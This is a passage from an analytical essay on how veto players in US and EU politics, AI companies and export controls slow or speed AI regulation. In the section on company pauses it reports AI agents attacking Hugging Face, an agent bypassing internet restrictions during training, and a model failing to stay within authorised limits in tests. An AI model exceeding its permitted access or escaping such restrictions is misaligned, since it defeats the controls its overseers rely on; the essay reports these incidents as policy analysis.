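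Even after so large a victory, the Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To overcome a presidential veto, they will need eleven, along with about 30 House Republicans. Until January, Senate Democrats can block a law that overrides the states, and after that Senate Republicans or the president can block one that protects them. The same vetoes have left the states free to experiment and prevented a national rule.

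The deadlock has also changed Washington's options. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Each new state law gives more people something to lose if Congress overrides it. It also raises costs for companies that operate nationally, which may make the industry more willing to accept a strict federal law. In the drift example, a remedy became possible once the contented player began to lose. State laws may be putting the companies in that position, but the industry has not yet accepted a federal law that leaves stricter state rules in place.

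State experiments are most useful when their mistakes stay local, as with rules on hiring or health care. They are a poor substitute for a national rule on systems that could cause harm everywhere. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general likewise asked Congress for mandatory safety testing and a ban on preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). So even people who defend state powers want Congress to act on the largest dangers, where deadlock has left the biggest gap.

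### Companies that can stop alone but not together

An AI company can continue or stop training without anyone else's consent. After its agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

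In September another agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

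OpenAI stopped after its own agents caused trouble, much as the player at 50 accepted a remedy only after losing something itself. But OpenAI did not then have to persuade anyone else.

A company can abandon its own restraint just as easily. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nobody outside the company could veto the change. Anthropic could still pause, as its training delay in November showed, but the decision now depended entirely on the company's judgement at the time.

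The further a slowdown is meant to hold back the frontier, the more companies must take part. Suppose five companies' next models would score 100, 98, 95, 90 and 80 on a capability measure. If only the leader stops, the frontier still reaches 98. Holding it to 90 requires the top three companies to stop, and holding it to 80 requires the top four. Each refusal also gives the other companies a reason to continue.

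A company may also delay its own model while seeing no need for a joint delay. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Six companies agreed to the White House accord because it requires less of them and does not limit the pace of training. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord's auditors might still make a later agreement easier if they give the companies and the government the same evidence of danger. That evidence would help if the parties disagreed about the facts, but it would not give a company that already understood the risk and preferred to continue any new reason to stop.

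### What each position can claim

People who want many vetoes can cite the defeat of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have discouraged fifty legislatures from acting until 2035, though nobody could know what AI would be doing by then. Blocking it kept the states' options open. The same argument doesn't work for a limit on frontier training, because when a veto blocks one, the decision about whether to continue passes to the most eager company.

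This and Hacker's account of how people exploit drift are the best evidence for those who want fewer vetoes. But the American record does not show that fewer vetoes would have produced a slowdown. In 2026 the president and House Republican leaders wanted to override the states, and the administration opposed slowing down. If they had needed nobody else's consent, they would probably have set a weak national standard and left few state rules beside it. Fukuyama could reply that in a parliamentary system the new majority could replace that standard in January, whereas the actual new majority faces a filibuster and a presidential veto.

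Washington had the same formal vetoes in July 2025 as in December 2026, but the leading proposal changed from a ban on enforcing state laws to a minimum standard that states could exceed. The election had changed who held the vetoes and who would write the bills. Sceptics about counting vetoes can cite this change, but they have more trouble explaining the companies, because each additional firm near the frontier is one more that has to take part in a slowdown.

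The drift example most supports those who would set different consent rules for different decisions, because they can ask in advance what should happen if nobody agrees. The June draft let both the freeze on state rules and the new federal duties expire after three years. Fiefia still objected to giving up state powers for that long, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A deadlock then would have ended the audits as well as the freeze. A better default might keep the audits and end only the freeze, but those who gain from weak rules would have to accept it first.

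## Whether divided governments can correct course fast enough

A remedy may come too late even if every veto player eventually accepts it, because AI keeps improving while people detect the mistake, agree on a response and carry it out.

Vetoes mainly slow agreement. They may help a government detect harms, because it has to listen to the parties whose consent it needs, and some of them will know about harms it has missed. Vetoes could make a remedy easier or harder to carry out. A party that helped write a rule has less reason to obstruct it, but a ministry or regulator that never agreed to the rule may not implement it.

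### How far AI moves while a government decides

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time it would take a skilled person, has been doubling roughly every four months. Before that, it doubled every seven months. If a government takes m months to decide and the doubling time is d months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in the meantime.

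| Length of the process | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 16 months | 16 times | 5 times |
| 40 months | 1,024 times | 52 times |

If the faster trend holds, there would be a fourfold rise in the eight months it takes to amend a law, and about a thousandfold rise in the forty months it takes to pass a new one. The slower trend gives only a 52-fold rise over the same forty months, so the estimate for a long process depends heavily on the doubling time.

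Anthropic's own examples show how much the rate can vary. Its models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Task length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and about every four months in the second.

A thousandfold rise from 12 hours would mean tasks that take one person about six years of full-time work. Nobody can yet test a model on tasks that long. METR, which runs the measurements, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Anthropic concedes that the curve may flatten, for example if chips or electricity run short, though it doesn't expect it to.

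Task length is also a poor measure of danger. METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured mostly on software tasks. A model that can handle tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what it can access and how well others can defend themselves. If a cyberattack takes 20 hours of skilled work, a rise from 10 hours to 40 may increase the danger much more than a rise from 5 to 10. Some harms hardly depend on task length. For example, software that screens job applicants can discriminate against them even if it can't handle long tasks.

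### Two European laws and the same vetoes

The European Union is a useful test because many parties take part in its lawmaking. The European Commission is the agenda setter because it proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, can both amend a proposal, and both must approve the final text.

A single state cannot block most AI legislation in the EU, because the Council decides it by qualified majority. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, compared several such rules by calculating what share of the possible groups of states could pass a measure in a union of 25 members. The share was 3.6% under the Treaty of Nice. A more permissive rule, which Spain and Poland vetoed, would have raised it to 22.5%. The later compromise, which is close to today's rule, gave 10.1%. Under unanimity, only one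 of more than 33 million possible groups could pass a measure, the group of all 25 states. Tsebelis concedes that these calculations do not account for what the states want. Governments that usually agree might pass laws often even under a demanding rule.

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI later amended the Act and postponed many of those duties. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists most of the dates.

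| Step | AI Act | Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission makes its proposal | April 21, 2021 | November 19, 2025 |
| Council agrees its position | December 6, 2022 | March 13, 2026 |
| Parliament agrees its position | June 14, 2023 | March 2026 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 9, 2023 | May 7, 2026 |
| Parliament approves the deal | March 13, 2024 | June 16, 2026 |
| Council approves the deal | May 21, 2024 | June 29, 2026 |
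| Law enters into force | August 1, 2024 | July 27, 2026 |

The Act took a little over 39 months and the Omnibus just over eight. The same institutions had to approve both, so the number of vetoes can't explain the difference. The Omnibus changed an existing law instead of creating a new one. It also had a deadline, because most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied from August 2, 2026. After the main bargaining on the Act was over, formal approval and publication took nearly eight more months, almost as long as the whole Omnibus.

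The Commission had proposed changes to data-protection and cybersecurity law on the same day as the AI amendments. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest and fast-tracked them so that they would take effect before the deadline. The amendments took effect six days early, while the other changes were still under negotiation.

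This speed left less time for advice. Three bodies give opinions on such laws but cannot veto them. All three delivered their opinions on the AI Act within nine months of the proposal (Council of the EU, 2024), before either Parliament or the Council had taken a position. On the Omnibus, the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, delivered its opinion on the day the negotiators reached their deal, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

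Support also weakened before the final vote. Parliament adopted its opening position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). It approved the final text by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) found growing divisions behind that majority. The Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise, and many French liberals and socialists withheld their votes. The law still passed because it needed only a qualified majority in the Council and a simple majority in Parliament.

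### Forty months to agree and forty to carry out

Problems in carrying out the Act prompted the Omnibus. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, missed their deadline in autumn 2025, as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reported. The Commission twice missed its deadlines for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*.

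These bodies' lateness had much the same effect as an informal veto because companies could not be sure how to comply, although none of the bodies appears to have refused to apply the law.

CEN and CENELEC responded partly by removing a stage of consent. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the usual formal vote, and any remaining comments would wait for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several were not expected until April 2027.

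The Omnibus moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for systems built into products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for hiring software will therefore have taken about 40 months to agree and about another 40 to carry out. With one veto fewer, the institutions might have agreed sooner, but someone would still have had to write the standards.

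### Correction or retreat

The preamble to the new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), presents the delay as a correction. It says that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, so keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified. It also says that the changes preserve the Act's level of protection. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said the law showed that Europe "can act with unity, ambition and speed" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS).

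Parliament and the Council also improved the proposal, which supports the idea that vetoes help with detection. They added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Such systems had spread since the Act passed. The ban also covers general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material with them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It applies from December 2, 2026, about a year after the Commission's original proposal.

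They also caught a flaw in the proposal. Under the AI Act, a company can sometimes decide for itself that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk, but it has to register the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop that requirement, which might have left regulators not knowing which companies to question. The final law keeps the requirement, though companies no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system.

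In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society groups call the Omnibus a retreat. They object that legislators weakened safeguards that had not yet taken effect, so nobody could know how well they would have worked. According to the groups, the Commission relied heavily on talks with industry and did not provide a robust assessment of the likely effects. Pressure from industry and the German government helped move AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into a separate safety law. The groups fear that companies will now attack any rule they dislike before it takes effect.

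The delay can also have lasting effects, because a company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it and a reason to launch early. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

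Postponing duties that companies did not yet know how to meet was a reasonable correction. The same reason doesn't justify the shorter database entries, because a company needs no technical standard to explain why it exempted itself. Legislators could also have delayed the duties without widening the exemption, by requiring systems launched during the extra 16 months to comply once the standards were ready.

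The Omnibus is weaker evidence about how quickly the EU could act on dangerous frontier models, because the duties it postponed concern particular uses of AI. It left the duties for general-purpose models in force and gave the Commission's AI Office more power over systems built on them. The Omnibus shows that European institutions can pass an amendment within eight months when most of them want it and a deadline is close. A proposal to restrict the most capable models might meet much more opposition.

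### One executive and three decisions on chips

The US president can change export controls without a vote in Congress. Starting in 2022, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips several times, focusing particularly on China (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a special licence to sell even the H20, according to Caixin Global (2025). In July the company said it would resume deliveries after reaching an agreement with the administration.

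On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the new rule on January 13, 2026, and the rule took effect on January 15, 38 days after Trump's announcement. Officials now decide these licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

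The administration went from restricting a weak chip to licensing a much stronger one in nine months. If it wanted to limit China's computing power throughout, at least one of those decisions was probably wrong. Its defenders could say that it had a different aim, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology, in which case the later decision might have corrected the earlier one. We can't tell from the speed of the change which account is true.

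The president also couldn't control the result alone. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing reportedly barred Chinese companies from buying the chip, according to Energy Daily. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned that American restrictions and Chinese policy together would help China's chip industry.

Some of these decisions would also be hard to undo. Euronews cited a report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026, far more than the 700,000 Nvidia had in stock. A later president could stop new sales within weeks but couldn't easily recover chips already in Chinese data centres.

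An example with invented numbers shows how accuracy can matter more than speed. Suppose a policy has gone wrong. One government changes it after two months, reconsiders every two months after that, and chooses correctly half the time. Another takes eight months to change it, chooses correctly 90% of the time, and then keeps its choice. Over two years, the fast government can expect to spend 13 months with the wrong policy and the slow one 9.6 months. The fast government would do better only if it chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

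The result changes if the wrong policy would cause permanent damage after six months. The slow government would then always act too late, while the fast one would have an even chance of having the right policy in place. A quick but unreliable decision-maker is most useful in this case, which is why the AI companies' ability to pause training at once matters.

### Pandemic responses

The first months of COVID-19 allow a broader comparison, because many governments faced the same threat at almost the same time. The main studies test veto-player theory only indirectly, since they measured how centralised or democratic governments were, or what their leaders wanted, more directly than how many veto players they had.

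In *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (2022), Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit compared how soon European governments announced school closures, national lockdowns and states of emergency. More centralised countries acted faster, which fits the theory. But countries with more effective governments and greater social trust acted more slowly. The researchers suggest that governments with a high opinion of their own capacity may have been too confident at first. If so, some of the delay came from misjudging the danger rather than from difficulty reaching agreement.

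*Political institutions and policy responses during a crisis* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2021), which looked beyond Europe, found that non-democracies had stricter measures before their first recorded case, but that democracies caught up on containment within a week of recording theirs. It found no difference between presidential and parliamentary democracies, although a president and a legislature can block each other more easily than a parliamentary government and its own majority can.

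Governments also copied one another. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions* (2020), Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues found that among rich countries, strong democracies were slower to start restrictions but more likely to follow nearby countries. Copying can save time because a government doesn't have to work out a remedy or persuade everyone from scratch, but governments can copy a mistake just as quickly.

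The clearest evidence that preferences matter comes from the United States, where the federal government left the hardest decisions to the states. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph and colleagues, 2021) traced when all fifty states adopted five social-distancing policies. Republican governors, and governors of states with more Trump supporters, were slower to adopt them, even after adjustment for other differences. Governors could order many of these measures themselves, so a governor who doubted the need for a policy could delay it even when no other veto player was involved.

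These studies measure how quickly, and sometimes how strictly, governments acted, but closing schools quickly was not necessarily wise. Many governments also bypassed their ordinary vetoes by using emergency powers, which rising case numbers and crowded hospitals helped them justify. A dangerous AI system might give much less public warning, and governments might disagree about whether there was an emergency.

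### Whether AI could make agreement cheaper

AI might shorten negotiations as well as the time available for them. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay about the Choice Transition to deliberate steering, suggests that AI assistants could negotiate for people or organisations and bring them finished agreements to approve. It also suggests that if both sides had secrets that affected a fair bargain, they could create AI agents for that negotiation alone, show them the secrets and delete them afterwards. In a third proposal, AI inspectors could examine a company or military site closely and reveal only whether it was keeping an agreement.

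AI agents could save a lot of time when many parties are involved. Twenty-seven governments form 351 pairs, so a two-hour conversation between each pair would take 702 hours in total, but AI agents could hold all of the conversations at once. The governments would still have to read the results and decide whether to accept them. The essay gives no test results for any of its proposals.

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind. Its system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, worked with small groups in Britain on contested political questions:

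1. Each person wrote an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the best overall ranking.
4. People criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. That is like four people changing sides in an evenly split group of 100.

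The effect is real but modest, and the participants had little to lose. They did not have to give up money, territory or military power, and none of them could block a law. The system also did not check whether the opinions it received were factually correct, so a group could agree on a false statement.

A larger trial took place in Kentucky in early 2025, when the county around Bowling Green asked residents for ideas about its future. Jigsaw, a Google unit, used AI to help summarise the results. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won support from at least 80% of voters, which suggests that people may agree on more than their politicians assume. But the participants chose to take part, and supporting an idea is easier than agreeing on which services to cut to pay for it.

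Negotiation between AI agents has been tested on a larger scale, though with less at stake. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including reaching agreements, while dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share. A government might therefore have to choose between an agent that is more likely to reach a deal and one that would get better terms.

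*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious problem when AI agents bought and sold goods for users. Different models got significantly different results, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. If one government had a much better negotiating model than another, the weaker side would have good reason to reject the agreement or refuse to use agents at all, and either would bring back the delay.

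Confidential bargaining is still mostly theoretical. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it but fears that the buyer will steal it. If both sides delegate to AI agents running on secure hardware, the buyer's agent can judge the idea and pass it on only if the buyer pays. The same principle could let a company prove something about a training run without revealing its methods. But the model assumes that both sides trust the hardware, and rival governments might spend years arguing about who should build it.

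Better negotiation can produce only deals that the parties would accept. If the current law is in the core, no mediator can find a replacement that every veto player prefers. AI might still help them find a trade on another issue or a way to compensate whoever would lose from the change. AI could also help experts draft technical standards sooner, which might have saved the EU more time than a faster vote in Parliament.
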